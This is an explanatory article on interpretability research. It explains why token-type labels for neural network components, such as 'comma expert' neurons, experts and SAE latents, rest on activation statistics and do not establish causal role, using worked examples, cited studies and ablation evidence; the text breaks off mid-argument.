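# Token-type labels for neural network components, and why they do not establish what a component does

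## What is a token-type label, and how is one made?

A token-type label briefly describes one part of a neural network by the text on which that part is active. Examples are "the comma expert" and "a first-position head". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these labels because a language model has thousands or millions of internal parts, and engineers don't assign their functions. Training sets the weights, and people have to find out afterwards what each part does. A label is a first guess that is quick to make and easy to remember. It sounds like a statement of the part's function, but the evidence behind it is usually only a record of when the part was active.

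### Tokens, the residual stream and the components

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Tokens are the words, word pieces and punctuation marks in the model's fixed vocabulary. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that carry a long vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. In this literature, a component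 "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output.

Most labels apply to four kinds of component. A neuron is one unit in a layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The neuron uses one vector of input weights to compute a single number, its activation, from the stream. It then multiplies a second fixed vector by that number and writes the result to the stream. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, call the input vector the neuron's key and the output vector its value. The key and the value are separate weights, so they can relate to different tokens.

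An attention head moves information between positions. It reads the residual stream at the current and earlier tokens, and writes a weighted mixture of the results into the stream at the current token.

An expert is a whole feed-forward network, one of many in parallel in a mixture-of-experts layer. For each token, a small router scores all the experts and selects the k highest. Each selected expert takes the residual stream at that position as input and adds a vector to it, scaled by the router's weight for that expert.

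A sparse-autoencoder latent sits outside the model proper. Researchers train the autoencoder (SAE) afterwards, on activation vectors x from the model, to rebuild each vector from a handful of units out of a very large set. In the version that Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

where TopK keeps the largest few entries of z, 32 out of 32,768 for one of their models, and sets the rest to zero. A latent reads x through one row of W_enc and writes one column of W_dec into the reconstruction x̂. The attraction is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and SAE training aims at units that respond to one.

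### From a record of activity to a name

The procedure is nearly the same for all four. Researchers choose a body of text, run the model on it, and record how strongly the component was active, if at all, at each token. They then sort the record by token, token category or position in the sequence, look for a pattern, and name the component after it.

Making a label requires choosing what counts as "active". A latent is active when its value is above zero, a neuron when its activation passes some threshold, and an expert when the router selects it. A head has no inactive state, since its attention weights at each position always sum to one, so people record which tokens the weights fall on. For experts, selection may be too loose a criterion. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that a selected expert can still output a vector close to zero, and they rank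 passages by the length of the vector that the expert adds to the stream.

The label also depends on how the routing record is sorted. *OLMoE* (2024), the paper on an open model with 64 experts per layer and 8 active for each token, sorts one record both by the current token and by the next token. Expert 58 in layer 7 looks like an expert for opening brackets when the record is sorted by the current token. Its list for the next token includes "such", "see", "which" and "including", and a reader who had only that list would give the expert a different name.

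A made-up example shows what the usual statistics measure. A text has 1,000,000 tokens, of which 50,000 are commas. A layer has 64 experts and its router picks 8 for each token, so an expert with an average load receives 8/64 of the text, or 125,000 tokens. One expert receives exactly that many, and 12,500 of them are commas. Its relation to the comma then comes out as

P(comma | active) = 12,500 / 125,000 = 10%
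P(active | comma) = 12,500 / 50,000 = 25%

Commas make up only 10% of the expert's input, and the expert receives only 25% of all commas. Each of those commas also goes to seven other experts. Someone might still call this one the comma expert, because 25% is twice the share it would receive if commas were spread evenly across the experts.

Bayes' rule ties the two fractions together:

P(active | comma) / P(comma | active) = P(active) / P(comma) = 125,000 / 50,000 = 2.5

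The gap therefore grows with the mismatch between how often the component is active and how often the token occurs. Suppose a rare surname occurs 20 times in the text and the router sends it to this expert every time. P(active | surname) is then 100%, while P(surname | active) is 0.016%. An SAE latent that fires on only 100 tokens, all commas, has the opposite pattern, with P(comma | active) at 100% and P(active | comma) at 0.2%. Either component could end up with a label that sounds exclusive.

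Published tables often give only one of these fractions. *OLMoE* reports P(active | token) under the name vocabulary specialization, counting only the router's top choice for each token. In layer 7, "Jesus" goes to expert 7 in 98% of cases and "Holy" in 80%. Readers cannot work out from these figures how much of expert 7's input is religious vocabulary. A list of an SAE latent's strongest examples has the opposite gap because it omits relevant text on which the latent did not fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) treats whether a latent fires on relevant text as a separate property, called sensitivity. It describes one known type of failure, in which a "math" latent may not fire on algebra because a narrower "algebra" latent fires instead.

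A single number can summarise how widely a component's activity spreads over the vocabulary. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, add up a neuron's activation on each token t, divide by its total activation to get a share p(t), and compute the entropy

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

An entropy of zero means that all the activity falls on one token. The maximum, which means an even spread over all tokens, is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or about 10.4 for 32,000 tokens. Neurons in the earliest layers of the ordinary model had entropies of roughly 9.3 to 9.5, equivalent to an even spread over 11,000 to 13,000 tokens. In versions of the model that keep only 64 units active in most layers, entropies fell to between 6 and 7, equivalent to some 400 to 1,100 tokens, which is much more selective but still far from one word per neuron. Since p(t) adds up activation over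 every occurrence, a common token gets a larger share than a rare one that produces the same activation each time.

As evidence for a label, people most often look at a list of top-activating examples, the passages on which the component was most active. This list shows only the peak of the component's activity. If the comma expert's twenty strongest passages all peak on commas, the list omits the 112,500 tokens in its input that are not commas.

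### A labelling study of six models

*Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (Antoine, Béchet and Langlais, 2024) is a typical study of this sort. It ran 5,000 English sentences, about 116,000 tokens, through six open mixture-of-experts models and recorded which experts the router selected at every layer. The sentences came from OntoNotes 5.0, a corpus with grammatical annotations. The study labeled each token with the part of speech of its word, so both tokens in "humanities" counted as nouns.

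For each layer and each part of speech, they found the k experts that handled the most tokens of that category, where k is the number of experts the router selects per token. Their specialisation score is the percentage of the category's tokens that those experts handled, averaged over layers and 13 parts of speech. The score amounts to P(active | category) for a small group of experts. It would equal k/N if the tokens were spread evenly over N experts.

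| Model | Experts selected per token | Specialisation score | Even spread | Accuracy of part-of-speech prediction from routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dbrx-base | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| deepseek-moe-16b | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.82 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

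Concentration was well above an even spread in all six models, and punctuation was the most concentrated category in each. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the sixteen experts received 84.5% of the punctuation. The highest share for nouns in the same model was 61.2%.

The even spread is an easy baseline to beat. A layer that sends most tokens to the same few experts would exceed k/N for every category, even if its routing ignored grammar. Antoine and colleagues also compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the corpus, which avoids the problem of unequal loads. The average divergence ran from 0.21 in dbrx-base to 0.73 in Qwen1.5-MoE, but they note that the scale has no upper bound and that it is hard to say what counts as a large value.

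They then trained a small classifier to predict a token's part of speech from its routing path alone, meaning the list of experts selected at each layer. The last column of the table gives the results. A baseline that ignored the model and guessed the most common part of speech for each word form scored 0.91, better than all six. Antoine and colleagues reasonably reply that the classifier had the harder task, since it never received the word. But it may have recovered the word indirectly. *OpenMoE* (2024) had found that its router sent particular tokens to the same few experts regardless of context, and a path that identifies the word is usually enough to predict its part of speech. The study therefore establishes that routing carries grammatical information, but not whether the router responds to grammar or to individual words. It also did not test the experts' effect on the output, because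 its "ablation study" removed layers from the classifier's input and left the models themselves intact.

Such patterns also do not carry over reliably from one model to another. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sorted 10,000 tokens into six types in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a different kind of router. Punctuation and function words had high routing entropy in this model, meaning that the router divided its probability among many experts. The two studies measure different things, but the label "the punctuation expert", which would have been easy to give in Phi-3.5-MoE, would have been a poor description of any expert in this model.

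### Labels written by language models

An SAE can have too many latents to name by hand (one that Lasy and colleagues use has 131,072), so researchers now have a language model name them. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces most of this work to a pipeline that Bills and colleagues built in 2023, in which GPT-4 read the passages that most activated a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 and wrote a description. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 forty top examples for each latent and labelled 540 latents for only about $50, including $45 for scoring.

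To score a label, a second model uses it to predict where the component is active in passages that the first model did not use. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two simpler tests. In detection, the scorer predicts whether the component is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the label.

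A label's score depends heavily on which passages are used to test it, and easier tests give higher scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate sets of articles for writing labels and scoring them, includes weak activations as well as strong ones, and adds harder negatives, which are passages where the latent is inactive but a similar one is active. Herbst and colleagues had a model label experts from the 20 passages that activated each most strongly, tested the labels on 10 active and 10 inactive examples, and found F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of "active" answers that are right, and recall, the share of active cases found.) Lasy and colleagues tested the same labelling method more strictly, with 15 active and 85 inactive examples, and got F1 scores of 0.38 on one model and 0.31 on another.

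Part of that drop comes from the smaller share of active examples. A scorer that labels every example "active" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of active examples. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67 on the balanced test and 2 × 0.15 / 1.15 = 0.26 on the test with 15% active examples. On the latter test, a plain list of the 100 tokens that most often reach an expert scored 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.34 on OLMoE-1B-7B. Lasy and colleagues scored 0.49 and 0.60 with labels built from the SAE latents that best predict the router's choice. On these two models, then, token lists of the "comma expert" sort are weak descriptions even of when an expert is selected.

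A label can also score well because of how the test is laid out. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE latents. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number used in inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The labels still carried some information. On passages cut at random points, so that the position of the peak gave no clue, one scorer's predictions correlated with real activations at 0.331 when it had the right label and at 0.013 when it had another latent's label.

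Rankings of individual latents look even less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text, the wording, the random draw of examples and the model that writes the labels. They found that, together, these choices affected scores more than the SAE's design did. On three tests, including simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring latents on one draw of examples had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another draw from the same text.

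### Three claims in one label

All of these scores measure how well a label predicts activity. People often use a label to claim more than that, and "comma expert" can be used to make three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the component responds to commas. Counts, entropies and detection scores are all evidence for or against it, and in the invented example it is true in a limited sense.

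A stronger claim is that the component writes something related to commas, raising or lowering particular logits. Knowing which tokens activate the component is not enough to establish this. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) show a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, but promotes the concept of war when amplified. Together, the activating text and the promoted concept suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a label based only on the activating text would miss. Across several models, they found that descriptions made from activating text were better at predicting activation, while descriptions made from promoted tokens were generally better at predicting the effect of amplifying the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures the overlap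 between input and output as the fraction of a feature's top activating tokens that are also among the tokens it promotes. For a comma expert, that fraction might be high if the expert promotes more commas, or zero if it promotes "and" and "which".

The strongest claim is that the model uses what the component writes, meaning that later layers or the final prediction would change without it. A component can write a vector that has little effect on either. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads erase what earlier layers have written. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that reading a component's output through the unembedding matrix gives only its direct effect on the logits and misses its effects through later layers. The paper describes top-activating examples as correlational evidence and treats the resulting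 descriptions as hypotheses to test. For the comma expert, a test would mean replacing its output at the 12,500 commas it receives and measuring how much the model's predictions change.

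## Why does responding to a kind of token not establish a causal role?

Counts of a component's activity can't establish its causal role, meaning what its output changes in later layers or in the prediction. Components with identical counts can have very different effects, no matter how much text the counts cover.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply them to interpretability. Association is about whether two things go together in data that nobody has interfered with. Intervention is about what happens to one thing when somebody changes the other. A counterfactual concerns a single case that has already happened, and how it would have turned out if one thing had been different. For a neuron that fires on commas, the three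 levels look like this:

- Association: P(active | comma), or P(next token | active)
- Intervention: P(next token | do(activation := 0))
- Counterfactual: the prediction the model would have made at this comma, in this sentence, with the activation at 0

Pearl's do( ) notation means setting a value by hand rather than observing it. In ordinary text, nearly all the positions where a comma neuron is at 0 have no comma. The model's predictions there would differ from its predictions after commas even if the neuron had no effect. The token is a common cause of the neuron's activity and the prediction, so the two correlate. If a researcher runs the model on a comma and sets the neuron to 0, the comma is still in the input, so any change in the prediction comes from the intervention.

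Joshi and colleagues place activation logging, which every token-type label is based on, at the level of association. They class ablation and steering (adding a vector to the activations) as interventions, a higher level, and hold that evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. They also treat high scores for machine-written labels as only association, citing 2025 work by Heap and colleagues in which such scores were high even on random structure.

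Researchers often write as if they had stronger evidence than they do. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 extract 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compare the wording of each with the method behind it. They classified wording into three levels, from weakest to strongest: association ("activates on", "fires when"), intervention ("ablating X degrades Y") and counterfactual ("encodes", "computes", "performs"). The wording went beyond the method in 53.5% of the 185 claims that had a valid score, and by two levels in 12.4%. The claim "this expert performs comma processing" would be two levels too strong if only routing counts supported it.

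The 53.5% figure is uncertain, partly because the seven language models that classified the claims agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some of the wording may also be convention, as when people write "the circuit" for the circuit they happened to find. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues present the result as evidence about the field's vocabulary and warn against reading it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

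Their requirements for counterfactual claims are arguably too strict for the simplest questions. They hold that a counterfactual needs a structural model, an account of what stays fixed when one variable changes, and that replacing an activation doesn't supply one. But a trained network is a known computation, so a researcher can rerun the same sentence with one neuron set to 0 and everything before it unchanged, and see what the network would have predicted. Broader claims are harder to establish, such as the claim that this neuron is the only route by which commas affect the prediction, since other components may produce the same effect. Most token-type labels are based only on association, without any intervention.

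### Two neurons with the same token table

A small invented example shows why that step matters. Neurons A and B sit in the same layer and have the same input weights. Both fire on every comma in a text and on nothing else, with the same activation z each time. To keep the arithmetic short, the residual stream has only two dimensions. A writes z × (1, 0) into it and B writes z × (0, 1). All later layers read the stream through the weights (1, 0), so what they receive from each neuron is

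A: z × [(1, 0) · (1, 0)] = z
B: z × [(0, 1) · (1, 0)] = 0

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commas on which it is active | 100% | 100% |
| Share of its activity that falls on commas | 100% | 100% |
| Tokens that follow when it is active | same as B | same as A |
| Rise in loss at commas after removal | 0.3 | 0 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A rise of 0.3 means that this probability typically falls to e^−0.3, or 74%, of what it was, for example from 0.50 to 0.37.

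The activity record cannot separate A from B, however much text it covers. Both are active at the same positions and followed by the same predictions, so even their correlation with the model's output is the same. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses like this, which a given way of examining the model cannot distinguish. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

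In this example, inspecting the output weights would also have worked, because everything downstream reads the stream in one known way. In a real model, many later layers read it, each with its own weights and nonlinearities, so it is usually easier to remove the neuron and measure the effect. It also matters which tokens the loss is averaged over. If commas make up 5% of the text, removing A raises the loss averaged over all tokens by only 0.015, which is easy to dismiss.

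### Selective units that the network hardly needs

Researchers working on image networks met this problem years ago. An image classifier assigns each picture to a class, such as cat or ship, and many of its units respond mainly to one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether those units matter most. Their selectivity index compares a unit's mean activity on its favourite class, μ_max, with its mean activity on all the others, μ_rest:

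selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to all classes, and 1 means it responds to only one. A unit with a mean activation of 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

They then set units to zero one at a time and measured the loss on test images. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units were, if anything, less important. Removing selective units from a 50-layer network for the much larger ImageNet collection also did no more damage than removing others. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The results were similar when they replaced the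 selectivity index with mutual information, which gives credit to a unit that carries information about several classes.

Single removals can underestimate shared work, though. If three units carry the same signal, the network may survive the loss of any one of them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, raised this objection to the earlier experiments, which Morcos had led, and intervened on training instead. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

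loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean selectivity index)

Cross-entropy is the ordinary classification loss. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

In ResNet18, an 18-layer network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity at α = −1 cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy increasingly. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about 2% when it fell by a factor of about 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced ResNet18's accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5.

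The networks could have reduced the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective linear combinations of units in each layer. The selectivity of these combinations also fell under the penalty, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

So a network can learn these tasks with much less class selectivity than it ordinarily develops. This is weaker evidence about a selective unit in an ordinary network, because training with a penalty on selectivity produces a different network, and the ordinary network may rely on units that the penalized one never developed. Finding out what a particular unit does still requires intervening on that unit.

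Other experiments have found some link between a unit's selectivity and its importance. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed units cumulatively from small fully connected networks, in order of selectivity. Selectivity again failed to predict the damage when they ranked all of a network's units together, but when they ranked each layer's units separately, removing the more selective ones did more damage, at least in networks with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero.

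They reconcile the two results by Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose two early-layer units have selectivities of 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points. Two late-layer units have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, yet over all four units the correlation between selectivity and damage is −0.87. In real networks, selectivity also tends to rise with depth, and Morcos and colleagues found that removing early units did more damage than removing late ones. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because they found no positive relationship within the later layers either. Redundancy may account for the rest, since they removed units one at a time.

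Averages over classes can also hide an effect. Amjad and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing individual units hardly changed overall accuracy. But removing the ten most informative units for a given class from one layer of the image network AlexNet reduced the network's detection of that class by more than 40% on average. The effect did not always match the label, since according to Leavitt and Morcos, the class affected by removing a unit was sometimes different from the one the unit was selective for.

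*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) investigates why training produces selective units if finished networks hardly need most of them. It follows the 50-layer ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (the first pass through the training images), then fell within a few epochs in all but the last of the network's four modules. Strongly penalizing selectivity in the first three modules did lasting harm if the penalty applied from the start, but almost none if it began after the first epoch.

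In the fully trained network, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random ones in the early and middle modules, but more in the last module. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective units are vestiges of early training. A class label on such a unit would correctly describe its responses but suggest a role the unit has lost.

None of this transfers directly to token-type labels, because a class is something an image network has to output, whereas a token type is usually a property of the input, and early ablations in language models gave mixed results. The form of a good test does carry over. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) starts with a weak hypothesis, that if feature selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons. Finding them proves little, since they could exist without mattering. The strong version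 predicts that removing a neuron selective for a feature will lower accuracy on inputs with that feature, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. The paper also gives a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread over many neurons, in which case removing such a direction should do more damage than removing any one neuron. For comma neurons, the strong version predicts that removing each one raises the loss at commas, and raises it more for the more selective ones. It therefore predicts equal damage from removing neurons A and B, which are equally selective, and that prediction fails.

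### Important neurons without a token type

A component can also matter a good deal without favouring any token in its output. Other researchers had already noticed entropy neurons in GPT-2. These neurons sit in the last layer and have unusually large output weights, but the weights seem to do almost nothing when projected onto the vocabulary, the usual quick way to guess what a component writes. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these neurons act.

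The explanation lies in a normalisation step between the last layer and the logits. Leaving out some learned constants,

logits = W_U (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

where x is the final residual-stream vector, sd(x) is the standard deviation of its entries and W_U is the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 Small, x has 768 dimensions, and W_U maps about a dozen directions among them almost to zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions, so their output adds next to nothing to any logit. It does make sd(x) larger, however, and the division then shrinks all the logits together.

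Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If sd(x) doubles and nothing else changes, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking is the same, but the model is much less confident. The neurons are named after the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its spread, which has increased. Direct projection misses nearly all of this effect, even though there are no later layers here for it to pass through.

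Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in loss twice, once normally and once with sd(x) frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, they differed substantially, and in some cases freezing sd(x) left only a small fraction of the effect. They also found entropy neurons in several model families of the time, in models up to the size of LLaMA2 7B.

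It is also hard to describe what activates these neurons as a token type. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of ordinary text, repeated once. The average activation of four of the six neurons changed substantially in the second half, although the tokens were identical. One of the four had a particularly strong effect. When they capped its second-half activation at its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been reducing the model's confidence that the repetition would continue. Disabling an attention head that detects repeated text lowered the neuron's activation, which suggests that it responds to the repetition and not to particular words.

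A count over ordinary text might still produce a list of favourite tokens for this neuron, and someone could name it after them. The name would give no hint of what the neuron does. Its removal would also look harmless in a test that records only which token comes out on top, since entropy neurons rarely change that. (The paper also describes token frequency neurons, which shift predictions towards or away from how common each token is.)

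### Neurons that write against their own token

Sometimes the label fits the input almost perfectly and still suggests the wrong role. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that detect particular tokens in OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either at zero or active, and nobody has to choose a threshold. Over more than 5 million tokens of text, they selected neurons in three steps:

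1. At most five different tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations.
2. Of these tokens, only those on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the time count as detected.
3. The detected tokens together still account for at least 95% of the activations.

To pass, a neuron must have P(active | token) of at least 95% for each detected token and P(detected tokens | active) of at least 95% for the group. The invented comma expert scored 25% and 10% on these measures. Voita and colleagues left the token that marks the beginning of a text out of the count because it accounts for most of the activity of many neurons.

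A search of the first half of the 66-billion-parameter model's layers found 5,351 such neurons. Most detect variants of a single word. One neuron in layer 10 fires on "school", "School", "schools", "schooling" and a few similar tokens, regardless of the preceding text. "The school neuron" is an excellent description of the input it responds to.

Projected onto the vocabulary, its output weights promote "girl", "boy", "House" and "district", and most strongly suppress "school" and its variants. Similarly, a neuron in layer 5 that detects "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of the token detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them, though these are not always the tokens they suppress most.

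This makes sense, because the residual stream starts from the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, which is usually different. Voita and colleagues argue that the model explicitly removes the current token, rather than just letting other updates outweigh it, and also adds candidates for the next one. That fits the hints of erasure that Elhage and colleagues had seen. The business feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in newer models, which promotes war, is a milder mismatch of the same kind.

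The 80% figure comes from the output weights, not from an intervention. The weights are good evidence that these neurons write something opposed to their trigger, but they don't show how much the model relies on it, because dozens of later layers can still amplify, cancel or transform what a neuron in layer 5 or 10 writes. One way to test this would be to silence the "weather" detectors and see whether the word stays in the residual stream longer and whether the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

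## How does token frequency create the appearance of specialisation?

Some tokens are thousands of times more common than others, and that alone can make a component look specialised. Common tokens rank highest if researchers count how often a component handles each token, but rare tokens rank highest if they divide each count by how common the token is. Either statistic can produce a plausible label for a component that is equally likely to handle any given token.

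### Raw counts favour common tokens

In the invented layer, an expert that received a random eighth of the text would still get 0.125 × 50,000 = 6,250 commas. The comma is one of the most common tokens in English, so it could easily top the lists of all 64 experts.

Researchers still publish lists of this kind. *Self-Routing* (2026) assigns each of about 4.5 million token positions to the router's first-choice expert and lists the 20 tokens each expert received most often. From the middle layers onward, the lists show patterns of punctuation, numbers, word fragments and function words (grammatical words such as "of" and "the"). The differences between the lists are evidence of a preference, since experts without one would all have nearly the same list. But a list of counts doesn't show how strong the preference is, or even its direction. An expert that received 5,000 commas would have fewer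 than its share of them, but the comma might still be first on its list.

Labels written by language models can go wrong in a similar way. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE that was active on the "i" of "i.e." in 11 of its 20 example passages. The labelling model described the expert as predicting the second half of common abbreviations. This label did not cover the other passages, in which the expert was active on the "j" of "jungle", the "An" of "Answers" and the drive letters in file paths. On the scoring test, the expert was active on every passage that matched the label, but the label matched only 30% of the passages on which the expert was active.

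### Ratios favour rare tokens

The usual correction is lift, a token's share of the component's activity divided by its share of the text:

lift = P(token | active) / P(token) = P(active | token) / P(active)

The comma expert's lift is 2, whether calculated as 10% / 5% or 25% / 12.5%. An expert with 6,250 commas has a lift of 1, meaning commas are neither over- nor under-represented among its tokens.

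Lift can't exceed 1 / P(active), because P(active | token) can't exceed 1. This limit is 8 for this expert and much lower for a component that is active on most tokens. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports a neuron in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small that is active on 70.9% of tokens, so its lift on any token is at most 1 / 0.709 = 1.41. Components that are active on most tokens also overlap a great deal by chance. If two unrelated neurons are each active on 95% of tokens, the tokens that activate both make up about 90% of those that activate either. Balogh uses this figure as the baseline for a group of neurons whose overlaps reach 99.8%.

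The trouble with lift comes from small counts. Suppose a surname occurs 20 times and 10 of those go to the expert. Its lift is (10/20) / 0.125 = 4, twice that of the comma. If the router had no preference, the chance of 10 or more would be

Σ (from j = 10 to 20) C(20, j) × 0.125^j × 0.875^(20−j) ≈ 0.00005

or about 5 in 100,000. That looks convincing for one surname chosen in advance. But a text can contain 20,000 different tokens that each occur about 20 times, and about one of them per expert would pass by luck, or some 66 in the whole layer. Even rarer tokens are worse. A token that occurs once has a lift of either 0 or 8, so a list sorted by lift would begin with one-off tokens that happened to reach this expert.

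The Bonferroni correction partly addresses this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20,000 tokens and one expert, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0000025, and the surname would pass only if at least 12 of its 20 occurrences went to that expert. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

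Both methods need an accurate probability for each test, but the calculation above assumes that the 20 occurrences are independent. In real text, they may all come from two articles about the same person, and the router will probably treat them alike, so the true probability of a lucky result is higher. Balogh accounts for this in confidence intervals by resampling whole sequences instead of single tokens.

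For common tokens, even a trivial preference can be statistically significant. The number of commas that a random expert receives has a standard deviation of only 74, so 6,563 commas would be more than four standard deviations above expectation, with a lift of 1.05. One of Balogh's neurons is active on 67.2% of all tokens and on 71.8% of those that activate a particular second neuron. The ratio of the two rates is only 1.07, but the p-value is below 10^−300. A p-value should therefore be reported with an effect size.

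### A score for the whole mix of tokens

Herbst and colleagues avoid picking out single tokens by comparing an expert's whole mix of tokens with the mix in its layer. They group the vocabulary into k clusters of tokens that have similar vectors in the unembedding matrix. With k = 50, one cluster contains three-digit numbers, and with k = 5,000, one contains words about bees. P(c) is the share of the expert's tokens that fall in cluster c, and Q(c), the base rate, is the average of that share over all experts in the layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

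M(c) = [P(c) + Q(c)] / 2
S = ½ Σ P(c) log₂[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂[Q(c) / M(c)]

The score is 0 if the expert's mix of clusters matches the layer's and 1 if they share no clusters. With only two categories, commas and everything else, the comma expert has P = (0.10, 0.90) and Q = (0.05, 0.95), so the score is 0.007. The surname with a lift of 4 would score about 0.00001 on its own because it makes up so little of the expert's input, so a surname that is overrepresented by chance barely affects the total.

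However, small chance differences add up across thousands of clusters. An expert that drew n tokens at random would have an expected score of roughly (k − 1) / (8n ln 2). With k = 5,000 clusters, that is 0.007 for an expert with 125,000 tokens and 0.036 for one with 25,000, so experts that receive fewer tokens would look more specialised. To correct for this, Herbst and colleagues simulate a random expert for each real one, drawing the same number of tokens from the layer's base rate, and subtract its expected score from the real expert's score.

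Their base rate counts every expert equally, however few tokens it receives, so a few narrow and little-used experts can shift the standard for all the others. Suppose a layer had two experts, one receiving 900 tokens, 10% of them commas, and the other receiving 100 tokens, all commas. Commas would make up 19% of the layer's tokens, but the base rate would be 55%.

They ran a million tokens through OLMoE and scored each expert twice, once on the tokens it received and once on the tokens its output promoted most when projected onto the vocabulary. Input scores rose in the early layers and again, more strongly, in the middle ones. Output scores rose sharply in the late layers. (The authors don't rely on output scores in early layers, where the projection is noisy.) The two scores can differ widely for the same expert:

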